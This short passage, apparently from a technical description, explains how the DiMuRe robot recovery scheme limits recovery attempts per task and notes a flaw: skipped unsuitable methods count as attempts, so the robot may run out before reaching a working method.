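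DiMuRe allows three recovery attempts per task and reserves movement steps for finishing the task. But it counts methods it skips as unsuitable as attempts, so the robot can run out of attempts before it reaches a method that would have worked.
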